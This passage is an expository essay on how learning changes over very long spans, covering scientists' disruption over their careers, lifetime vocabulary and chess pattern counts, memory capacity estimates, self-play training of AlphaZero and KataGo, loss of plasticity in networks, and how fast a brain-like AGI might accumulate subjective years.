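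A constant chance per paper also doesn't show that each paper contains a new idea. The chemist could invent one catalyst at 30 and try it on a different reaction in each of her next 80 papers. Any of them might become her most cited, so her record would fit the rule even though she had only one new idea. Research on hot streaks suggests that something like this is common, because the works in a streak tend to resemble one another. Fame could also hide a decline, if readers cite her later papers because they know her name.

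To count a scientist's ideas, specialists would have to read the papers. They could do this with the names and dates removed, listing the ideas in each paper that appear in none of the others. Nobody has done this for thousands of careers, so researchers have turned to citations as a substitute.

### Do older scientists disrupt less?

The usual substitute is the disruption index. It sorts later papers into those that cite a given paper but none of its references (n_i), those that cite both (n_j), and those that cite only the references (n_k):

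D = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k).

If 60 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the paper's D score is 0.4. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced the work it built on.

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans analyzed a database of 241 million articles, concentrating on 1.1 million scholars who had published at least ten papers over 20 years or more. The average age of the work these scholars cited rose from eight years at the start of a career to twelve after forty years. This increase, about one month per year, was larger than the average for all papers would predict. The scholars' own papers also became less disruptive.

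A later version appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that this version covered 12.5 million scientists and separated disruption from novelty, meaning links between previously unconnected work. Disruption fell with age, but novelty rose.

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures citing habits. A paper can score 0.33 based on three later papers. In the same data, Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries in science, with over 56 per cent of papers scoring above zero on average, compared with 27 per cent in China. They conclude that younger researchers use references differently, and that any further interpretation is speculation. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in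 Science* (2025) found that several other indices also fall with academic age, but those rely on citations too, so they don't answer the objection.

*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王, 2026) reports on a study, published in October 2026, of about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. Their chance of producing a highly disruptive paper fell over time, but their chance of producing a persistently disruptive one rose from about 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent. A persistently disruptive paper displaces the work it cites, and later papers do not displace it. Such papers are more likely to win awards, including Nobel Prizes, according to *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026), so persistent disruption may be the better measure of important ideas.

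But the rise may not come from better ideas. The researchers suggest that senior scientists' papers last because senior scientists attract more citations, press coverage and funding. Balazs Aczel, who was not involved, points out that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to co-sign the paper, and readers can't tell from the author list whose idea it was.

### Attachment, time or exhaustion

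If older scientists do have fewer new ideas, it may be because they stay attached to the ideas they started with. Cui and colleagues found that the work a scientist cites most often typically dates from just before their first paper. Scientists whose biggest success came in their first five years shifted towards older references faster than those who succeeded late. Evans compares those who succeeded early to ageing musicians whose fans want only the old hits. Scientists who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work.

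Cui's team also argue that older scientists actively resist new ideas, because the share of their papers containing at least one critical citation rises by about 15 per cent over thirty years. This is weak evidence, since their method counts as critical any citation that compares or contrasts two results. Staša Milojević found in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) that senior authors cite more old foundational works but generally don't fall behind their junior colleagues in keeping up with their field.

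If attachment were the whole explanation, people who keep changing fields shouldn't decline. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. They assumed that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows as N^β, where N is the number of papers. Herbert Simon, of the ten-year rule, has a β of 0.72, so his number of fields rose by about 65 per cent each time his number of papers doubled. For a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23, it rose by 17 per cent.

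Disruption fell with age in every group, but the quarter of scientists who moved between topics most (those with the highest β) were about as disruptive late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were at the start. They were also less tied to their early references, so attachment to those references may explain part of the decline, though their work still became less disruptive with age. Moving between topics may not be what made them different, because they were more disruptive from the beginning.

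Lack of time is a good explanation for falling output. Senior scientists manage laboratories, sit on committees and review other people's work. If they spend half as long on research, they should publish about half as many papers, each with the same chance of success, which is what equal odds would look like. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors who were still publishing levelled off at about three papers a year after 50, while a growing share stopped publishing. But lack of time alone doesn't explain why each paper should be less disruptive, unless busy people also read less new work, as Steimer suggests. Lack of time is also a poor explanation for composers and poets, since most of them don't run departments.

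The general fall in output is consistent with people using up a fixed stock of ideas, but the rise in novelty is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Someone who knows 20 methods can pair them in 190 ways, and someone who knows 40 can pair them in 780, so learning can supply new combinations faster than a person uses them up. The steady output of professors who stay active is also evidence against exhaustion, but weaker evidence than it seems, because their students may be having many of the ideas.

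A person might still exhaust one narrow field, as Mascagni may have done with opera. If so, moving to a new field should help them have new ideas again. Comparing people who move with people who stay can't test this, because people who still have new ideas may be more likely to move. A better test would follow scientists forced to change subject, for instance when a funder closes a whole programme, and compare their work before and after the closure with that of similar scientists whose programmes continued.

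## Words and chess patterns: how much a person stores over a lifetime

Our closest measures of how much a person learns over a lifetime come from vocabulary and chess. Researchers have counted the words native speakers know, since a speaker either recognises a word or doesn't, and a chess player's memory for positions gives some idea of how many patterns the player has stored. Nobody has made a similar count of the ideas in thousands of scientific careers.

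### Words at twenty and at sixty

In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) tested 221,268 people online. Each test mixed 67 real words, drawn from a list of 61,800, with 33 invented ones, and people marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of invented words a person marked from the share of real words they marked. They counted lemmas, which are words without their inflections, so *display*, *displays* and *displayed* count once.

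The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 42,000 lemmas, and the median 60-year-old knew 48,200. The gain of 6,200 over forty years is about one new word every two and a half days. Someone who starts learning words at two and knows 42,000 at 20 has learned more than six a day, so the rate falls about fifteenfold after 20.

The comparison uses different people at each age, and 60-year-olds who take vocabulary tests online may be unusually keen readers. Vocabulary also varies widely among people of the same age. Among 20-year-olds, those at the 5th percentile know 27,100 lemmas and those at the 95th know 51,700, a difference about four times the gap between the medians at 20 and 60.

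The test counts a word as known if people recognise that it exists, although they can use fewer than half of the words they recognise. But it also misses much of what adults learn, because the list leaves out proper names and many names of plants, insects and chemicals. A botanist could learn thousands of words after age 20 without scoring any higher. And 60-year-olds at the 95th percentile already knew 91 per cent of the list, so their scores had little room to rise.

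Many new words don't add a new concept. Someone who knows *effort* can understand *effortlessly* with almost no extra learning. When Brysbaert's team grouped related words into families, the median number known rose from 11,100 at age 20 to 13,400 at age 60, or about one new family every six days. Even a new family may only add a rarer word for a familiar idea, as *jocund* does for someone who knows *cheerful*.

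### Why a perfect learner would also slow down

Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that a person who gets all their language from conversation hears and speaks about 11.7 million words a year. Suppose this person never forgets a word after meeting it once, and that words turn up at random. By the age of 20, they have a 90 per cent chance of having met a word that occurs once in every hundred million words. For a word that occurs once in a billion, the chance is 21 per cent at 20 and 50 per cent at 60. Like the learner in Novikov's model, they learn more slowly over time because what they still don't know rarely comes up.

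Linguists describe this pattern with Herdan's law, which says that the number of different word forms in a text grows as a power of its length. For rarer words, Brysbaert's team use an exponent of about 0.56. Between the ages of 20 and 60, the talker's exposure triples, but the number of forms they have met not quite doubles, from 84,000 to 157,000. After a thousand years of conversation, the total would be about 770,000, and they would still be meeting more than one new form a day.

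New word forms keep appearing, with no sign of stopping, even in a collection of a trillion words from the web. But these forms include names, misspellings, inflections and foreign words, so their continued appearance doesn't mean that the number of concepts is unlimited.

Rarity may not explain all of the slowing. In *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words*, scores rose by 3.8 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 30, 1.7 between 40 and 50, and 0.6 between 60 and 70. If each equal percentage increase in exposure raised scores by the same amount, the last two gains would have been about 2.1 and 1.4 points. Older Catalan speakers may forget more or read less, or their generation may have had a different education.

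### Counting a master's patterns

Chess masters can look at a position for a few seconds and rebuild most of it from memory. They lose their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random, so they don't simply have better memories (Chase and Simon, 1973). Players rebuilding a board put down several pieces quickly, pause for two seconds or more, and then put down several more. Chase and Simon treated each burst as one chunk and found that better players recalled more and larger chunks.

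This method counts only the chunks a player uses on one board. To estimate the total in memory, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that did the same task. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program picked out a conspicuous piece, checked whether the pieces around it formed a known pattern, and held up to seven such patterns in short-term memory. Simon and Gilmartin then extrapolated to the number of patterns the program would need to match a master. *Expert Chess Memory* gives their estimate as 10,000 to 100,000, though people usually quote 50,000.

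The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this estimate far too high, because a master might use one memory for the same formation wherever it appears on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested the idea by showing 25 players positions in which left and right were reversed. The reversal preserves every attack and defence but puts the pieces on less familiar squares. Masters' recall fell from 77 to 63 per cent, and experts' from 50 to 39. The average drop was 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4 points lost by a program that tied every chunk to particular squares.

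That is good evidence that players store many patterns together with their location. It doesn't rule out that they also store something more general, and Gobet and Simon accept that masters also have concepts such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

In *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000), Gobet and Simon used a newer program, which needed 500 stored patterns, or chunks, to imitate players rated about 1900, 10,000 for players rated about 2100, and 300,000 for masters. The last figure is six times the usual estimate, probably partly because the programs differ. The newer program could hold only three patterns in short-term memory instead of seven, so each pattern had to cover more of the board, and there are far more large patterns than small ones.

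These estimates are also very sensitive to small errors. In Gobet and Simon's fitted curves, the program recalled about 56 per cent of the pieces after five seconds when it had 10,000 chunks, and about 86 per cent when it had 300,000. Each tenfold increase in chunks therefore added about 20 percentage points. The larger version still fell 8 points short of real masters, and on this trend it would need about 750,000 chunks to match them. Gobet and Simon say they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters hold, and suggest that a modest number of extra templates (large patterns with slots for the pieces that vary) might close the gap instead.

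Their model also assumes that a person takes about eight seconds to form a new chunk. At that rate, 300,000 chunks would take about 670 hours, only 6 per cent of the 11,000 hours that players need on average to reach a rating of 2200. If the model is roughly right, players must spend most of their time on things other than memorising patterns, such as finding patterns worth remembering, working out what to do about them, and relearning what they have forgotten.

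### Does a fuller memory work more slowly?

In *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), Michael Ramscar, Harald Baayen and colleagues argue that older people do worse on many tests because they know more and so have more to search through. In their simulations, the performance of learning models changed as they acquired more knowledge, much as people's does with age.

In one common test, people memorise pairs of words, and older people find unrelated pairs especially hard. According to Medical Xpress (2014), Ramscar's explanation is that they have learned which words don't belong together. Someone who has met *lemon* and *treaty* thousands of times, but never together, will find the pair harder to learn than a 20-year-old will. Ramscar and Baayen (2014) add that older people are slower at telling real words from invented ones, but more accurate. People who speak two languages are also slower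 on similar tests, and this isn't considered a sign of decline.

How much a larger store would slow recall depends on how the brain searches it. The median 60-year-old's vocabulary is 15 per cent larger than the median 20-year-old's. If people checked every word in turn, a search would take 15 per cent longer. If they could halve the remaining possibilities at each step, as when looking up a word in a dictionary, it would take only about 1 per cent longer. The store grows by more than vocabulary does, though, because people also accumulate names, facts and memories of events.

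Some decline is too fast for accumulated knowledge to explain. *Detection of Age-Related Cognitive Decline Over Short Time Frames* describes healthy older adults whose best performance on a memory task, after allowing for practice, fell about 2 per cent a year over less than three years. Vocabulary grows only about 0.3 per cent a year between the ages of 20 and 60, so these people's knowledge is unlikely to have grown fast enough to slow them down that much.

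*Age and cognitive skills* tracked the same adults' literacy and numeracy over time and found that these skills decline only at later ages, and not inevitably in people who use them. This also challenges Ramscar's argument, because if a fuller memory were the main problem, the people who read and calculate most should decline most. However, literacy and numeracy tests don't mainly measure speed, so they don't directly test his argument.

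The main rival theory, from the psychologist Timothy Salthouse, is that mental operations in general slow from the twenties onwards. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* explains how this could harm thinking as well as speed. A listener who takes longer to make out the words of a sentence has less time to consider what it implies. But general slowing doesn't fit all the evidence either. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age*, a Finnish study of people aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before 20 and then fell, while reaction time declined surprisingly little.

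I think biological wear and the time needed to search a larger store probably both contribute to the slowing. Someone who lived for a thousand years without ageing would avoid the first but not the second. With the 770,000 word forms from the earlier example, checking each in turn would take about five times as long as at 60, while halving the possibilities at each step would take only about 13 per cent longer.

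### Abilities that peak in midlife

Some other traits and abilities, like vocabulary, rise with age while memory for new material falls. In 2025 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined published results on 16 traits and abilities into a single index, which peaks between the ages of 55 and 60. They wanted to explain why fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, peaks near 20 while career success typically peaks between 55 and 60, according to Science in Poland.

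The age at which the index peaks depends on how the traits are weighted. Gignac and Zajenkowski weighted them by their importance for real-world functioning. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, the late peak appears when experience-based capacities such as financial literacy and moral reasoning count alongside cognitive abilities. Suppose that between ages 25 and 60 a woman's reasoning score falls from 60 to 40 and her knowledge score rises from 45 to 60. With equal weights, her overall score falls from 52.5 to 50. If knowledge counts for 60 per cent, it rises from 51 to 52.

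Some parts of the index also aren't knowledge or skill. Conscientiousness peaks at about 65, according to Healthed's *Worried about turning 60?*, but a person can become more conscientious without learning anything new. Most of the data compare people of different ages at one time, as PsyPost notes, so differences between generations may distort the peak. The index is poor evidence that people keep forming concepts until 58, though it is a reasonable argument against judging a 58-year-old by reasoning tests alone.

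### A thousand years at two bits a second

Calculations of whether a person who kept learning for a thousand years would run out of memory usually start from a 1986 study by Thomas Landauer, which Merkle (1988) describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer analysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables and took a test minutes to days later. He estimated how much they had remembered by comparing their scores with those of people who had not seen the material, then divided that amount by the study time. The result was always close to two bits a second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

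At that rate, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day stores

2 × 57,600 × 365 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁷ bits a year.

That comes to about 3 × 10⁹ bits in seventy years and 4.2 × 10¹⁰ bits in a thousand years. The thousand-year total is about five gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity usually start from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) gives a rough figure of 10¹⁴, and Merkle cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* assumes 10¹⁵ synapses with 5 to 10 bits each, then divides by ten for redundancy. This leaves about one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁵ bits in total. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the same method gives 10¹⁴ bits, and storing information at Landauer's rate for a thousand years would fill about 0.04 per cent of that.

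The rate at which a brain takes in information matters even more than how much it can hold. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about 100 million times as much. The table shows how long a brain would take to fill up at each rate, counting only waking time.

| Rate of storage | Capacity 10¹³ bits | Capacity 10¹⁴ bits | Capacity 10¹⁵ bits |
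|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits a second (Landauer) | 240,000 years | 2.4 million years | 24 million years |
| 10 bits a second (behaviour) | 48,000 years | 480,000 years | 4.8 million years |
| 10⁹ bits a second (senses) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 17 days |

A brain that kept everything its senses took in would fill its synapses within weeks at most, unless it also stored memories somewhere else. *Graceful forgetting* lists other places they might be stored, including DNA and RNA, and concludes that limited capacity alone does not rule out a memory that keeps everything. Landauer's experiments suggest that people keep very little, but he did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Even at ten times Landauer's rate, a thousand years of memories would use less than half a per cent of 10¹⁴ bits.

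Language also takes little memory. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates the total for a native language at about 12 million bits. At two bits a second, a person could store that in 104 waking days. Children take years to learn a language, so something other than the rate of storage must limit them. The same seemed true of chess players, whose chunks would take 670 hours to store.

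### Forgetting, interference and new concepts

Memory could stop growing while nearly all of this capacity is unused. A person who stores 42 million bits a year and forgets a tenth of the total each year would level off at about 420 million bits, just as the doctor levelled off at 1,000 facts. That is less than a thousandth of a per cent of 10¹⁴ bits, and the person would be within 5 per cent of it after thirty years. A thousand-year-old would then know no more than a hundred-year-old, though they would know different things. But people forget some things more slowly than others. Brysbaert's team suggest that people rarely forget words, because vocabulary scores rose with age up to 70.

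Interference is harder to quantify. If the same synapses help to store many memories, learning something new can damage something old, so a person may not be able to use all of the synapses' theoretical capacity. If interference left only a thousandth of 10¹⁴ bits usable, that would still be enough for about 2,400 years of learning at Landauer's rate. But this estimate holds only if people keep learning equally well as the store fills, and artificial networks can lose the ability to learn after long training.

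A person also has to find what they have stored. *Graceful forgetting* points out that someone who keeps every memory must search all of them for what is relevant, but a discarded memory can't be recovered if it later turns out to matter. A thousand-year-old doctor who remembered every patient would have an advantage over a young one only if they could recall the relevant patients when needed.

A count of bits, words or chunks also does not measure how many concepts a person has. A player could fill five gigabytes with memorised positions without forming a new concept, and a new concept can reduce the number of items a person needs. Suppose a player has memorised forty positions in which a bishop attacks a knight defended by a pawn, and then grasps what the positions have in common. One general idea could replace the forty chunks. The count would fall by 39, but the player could now recognise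 the pattern on squares where they had never seen it.

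## Game-playing programs trained on more play than any human lifetime

A program that learns a game by playing against itself does not age, unlike the people in the earlier cases. Its designers can also save every version and match them against one another, so they can measure more directly what very long learning adds.

### How a program teaches itself

In 2017, Google DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play Go. It then used nearly the same method for AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Stronger programs have since replaced both, but DeepMind described the training of these two in unusual detail.

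The method is self-play, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. At its centre is a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. It takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The weights start out random, and training repeats these steps:

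1. The program searches ahead 1,600 times from the current position, using the network to choose moves to explore and to judge where they lead.
2. It picks a move, favouring those the search explored most, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's preferences, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
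4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent, but the search finds that the opponent has a strong reply and uses only 5 per cent of its tries on the capture. Training then moves the network's probability towards 5 per cent. The next search can examine other moves more deeply, which gives the network better results to learn from.

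### Hundreds of careers in forty days

The first AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, played 29 million games in 40 days. A professional who played 1,000 games a year, including practice games, would need 29,000 years to play that many, or 580 careers of 50 years each.

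The program learned much less from each game than people do. If it played at a steady rate, it needed about 2.4 million games to overtake the program that beat Lee. Lee was 33 when he lost, and at 1,000 games a year for 25 years, he would have played 25,000, about a hundredth as many. He also learned from teachers and books, so the number of games alone is a poor basis for comparing the two.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports similar totals for AlphaZero. Stockfish and Elmo were conventional champion programs.

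| Game | Games played | Training time | Program overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

The programs' ratings rise steeply and then flatten, as human ratings do. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At the end of training, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points.

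That flattening is weak evidence of a limit. Strong chess programs draw so often that even a clear improvement earns few rating points. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of its previous value three times during training, so by the end the same error changed the weights about a thousandth as much as at the start.

### KataGo's long run

KataGo, the open-source program that researchers used to grade professionals' moves, has a much longer record of play than any human. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, its creator, David Wu (2019), estimated that it reached roughly strong professional level with a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero needed, so a better method can replace a great many games. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that one improvement was to let the network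 combine information from the whole board at once.

Since November 2020, volunteers have been using their own computers for the current training run of KataGo, a Go program. By autumn 2026, KataGo's training site listed 106.3 million games, about as many as 2,100 people would play in 50-year careers at 1,000 games a year. The newest of the run's 958 networks was also the strongest, so KataGo had not reached a final plateau.

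Most of KataGo's progress in 2026 seems to have come from changes other than extra games. In March, the strongest network was one that a contributor had trained mostly on existing KataGo games, using a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The main run's latest network had the same basic design and size, so its weaker play came from how it had been trained. A larger network took the lead in April, and in August the run began switching to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. The number of games grew by only 15 per cent between spring and autumn.

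A network of a new type can't simply reuse the old one's weights, but it can learn from the stored games. KataGo's training run therefore resembles a series of students learning from the same game records more than one player's very long career.

### What moves the ceiling

To measure the effect of network size, Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago until they stopped improving. Their final ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of weights, N:

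final rating = constant + 400·α·log₁₀ N.

If α were 0.9, a network ten times as large would be 360 points stronger at the end of training and would score about 89 per cent against the smaller one. In this formula, the number of games does not affect the final rating. More games only bring a network of a given size closer to its ceiling. But the ceiling also depends on the training method, as KataGo's new optimiser showed.

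The pattern is different when the network grows along with the training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings in that study rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of training computation, and that this amount was the same for every board size. The imagined chess player who gained 50 points whenever her total practice doubled would follow the same kind of curve, but her brain would have to keep growing for the two cases to be comparable.

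Searching longer during a game also raises the level of play. After 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest without searching. The second figure is slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo, which beat the European champion. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 rating points. Better hardware can therefore strengthen a program without further training, whereas a person who has stopped learning has no way to calculate twice as fast.

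A game-playing program can improve only until it plays perfectly. On a 9 by 9 Hex board, Jones's program came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card. On a 9 by 9 Go board, Wu guesses that the best programs play perfectly most of the time, though nobody can prove it. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) left most of the main lines unchanged but considerably revised some side variations.

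On the full board, KataGo may be closer to perfect play than its rating suggests. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo won the deciding game of his match against KataGo by 11.5 points in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone start and far more time to think, but KataGo still couldn't overcome that handicap after training on over 100,000 years' worth of play. One explanation is that perfect play is only a few stones better than the best human play. A program could then win nearly every even game with a small advantage in points, and its rating could keep rising even with little left to learn.

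### Concepts, old and new

Ratings can't show whether long training produced new ideas or only fewer mistakes, so researchers have looked inside the network. In one technique, called probing, they record the network's internal activity for many positions and test whether a simple formula applied to that activity can predict something that matters to human players, such as whether a king is in danger.

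In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts by probing the program's network, although it had not been trained on human games. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games from different stages of training and found that the program first learned what the pieces are worth, then how to keep the king safe, and later which attacks would succeed. A 2021 version of the study describes a "critical period" in which opening play developed rapidly and many human concepts became detectable at about the same time. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the program uses it to choose moves.

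AlphaGo Zero's progress in Go also partly resembled a person's. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. But it learned ladders only much later, though people study these long zigzag captures in their first lessons. It also rediscovered professionals' corner sequences and then came to play previously unknown variations more often.

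In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human chess players lacked. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the program chose with lines it rejected, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that separated them, which they treated as a candidate concept.

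The researchers then applied two tests. The first used AlphaZero's moves in positions showing a candidate concept to train an earlier version that had not learned it. A real concept should help the earlier version choose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second test kept only concepts that fitted the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games better than its activity in human games. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both tests.

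Finally, four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new puzzles than in the first set. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that broke players' usual principles.

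This study is close to the experiment that could separate concepts from memorised moves in Go, because the players had to solve positions they hadn't studied. But it had only four players, and some of their gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut's team tested for this in the student networks by teaching them with random AlphaZero positions instead, and the networks improved much less. A similar comparison in people would need many more grandmasters.

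The results are good evidence that AlphaZero was still acquiring reusable ideas late in training, when its rating was rising slowly. They also suggest that discovering an idea takes much longer than learning it from examples. The student networks needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. Go professionals had the same advantage after 2016, because they could learn ideas that programs had already discovered.

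### A blind spot after millions of games

Long training can also leave gaps in a program's skill. KataGo and nearly every other Go program that researchers tested misjudged a rare type of position, in which a group of stones loops back on itself. Amateurs could exploit this to beat programs that no professional could beat in normal play.

According to Wu, such groups hardly ever arise in self-play, so the network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. People can usually grasp the exception after a few examples. KataGo's developers added many such positions to its training, and it now judges the vast majority correctly, but Wu says that nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely. The type of network doesn't seem to be the cause. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a research project on these weaknesses, trained a transformer-based Go program and found it vulnerable too.

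Playing more ordinary games would do little to improve a program's handling of a position that almost never arises, but practising that position can help. Go players have argued for centuries over a whole-board problem from an eighteenth-century collection, and strong programs failed badly at it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained KataGo for a week on games that explored only this problem. About halfway through, KataGo began to find moves that Wu had not seen in any earlier analysis.

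### When the task keeps changing

Self-play offers learning conditions that few human careers can match and that therapists and composers lack entirely. The rules never change, and the program has them in full, so it can test any plan before playing it. Every game ends with a clear result. The program always faces an opponent about as strong as it is, whereas a human champion may run out of equals.

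A network's skill is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero used the same method for chess and Go, but a network trained on chess plays Go badly. A person who changes careers, or a scientist who moves to a new field, has to learn the new work with the same brain that learned the old.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that standard networks can lose the ability to learn new tasks, a problem they call loss of plasticity. Researchers already knew that learning a new task can erase an old one. The team gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network with a single layer. An expanded version appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

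The later tasks were no harder and the network had as many weights as before, so the decline came from the learning process itself. AlphaGo Zero's steady improvement does not prove that self-play avoids this problem, because the program had only one task and its games changed gradually.

Dohare's team found a fairly simple remedy. After each example, their algorithm resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, and in their tests this seemed to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely. But a rarely used unit may hold knowledge about a rare situation, so resetting it could erase the kind of knowledge that Go programs lacked.

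Networks that only add up weighted inputs don't lose plasticity, but they can represent only straight-line relationships. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proposes units that keep some of that simplicity while still learning complex patterns. Researchers disagree about why networks lose plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies that attribute the loss to units that have stopped responding, and others that attribute it to the way the network's error changes as its weights change. Without an agreed cause, success on a few thousand tasks is limited evidence that a remedy would still work after a million.

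## Brain-like AGI that learns for subjective centuries

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, studies brain-like AGI, which could learn any subject a person can and would never stop learning. A game-playing program, by contrast, learns one game and stops learning when its designers end its training.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, begins with no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and want company. For a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the learning algorithm and most of the counterparts to these inborn drives, and the system would learn everything else.

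A large language model takes in new information through training, which changes its weights, and through conversation, which changes only its temporary activity. In a brain-like AGI, a single process would do both jobs. Suppose it has learned that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs after a rise in the minimum wage. It would work out a subtler theory that fits both, keep it and build on it, whether in its first month or after years of work. Byrnes calls this continual learning, and says that a person without it would have complete amnesia for anything new. He may overstate the contrast with language models, since people also have a short-term memory that may not depend on lasting changes in the brain.

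Such a system would never be finished, but it would eventually become as competent as an adult. Byrnes thinks this could take weeks to months, though he says the time is very hard to predict. The system could read and watch videos ten to a hundred times faster than a person. Ten copies could also talk to ten people for an hour, and the programmers might then merge what the copies had learned.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes roughly calculates how long it would take to simulate thirty years of a brain's activity. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that this takes about 10²⁴ operations. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ in 14 days of training. At that rate, thirty years of experience would take 140 days, which is about 80 times human speed.

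The calculation assumes that chips can share the work of brain-like learning as easily as they shared AlphaStar's. A 2015 comparison suggested that they can't, because the supercomputers of the time exchanged signals too slowly to run even one brain at normal speed. Byrnes replies that most connections in the brain are short, so most signals would stay within one chip. He estimates that only about a thousandth of the traffic would have to pass between chips.

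### How long a subjective century takes

A subjective year is a year's worth of experience for the mind in question, however long it takes by the clock.

| Speed relative to a human | A subjective century takes | A subjective millennium takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 years | 100 years |
| 100 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 37 days | 1 year |
| 1 million times | 53 minutes | 9 hours |

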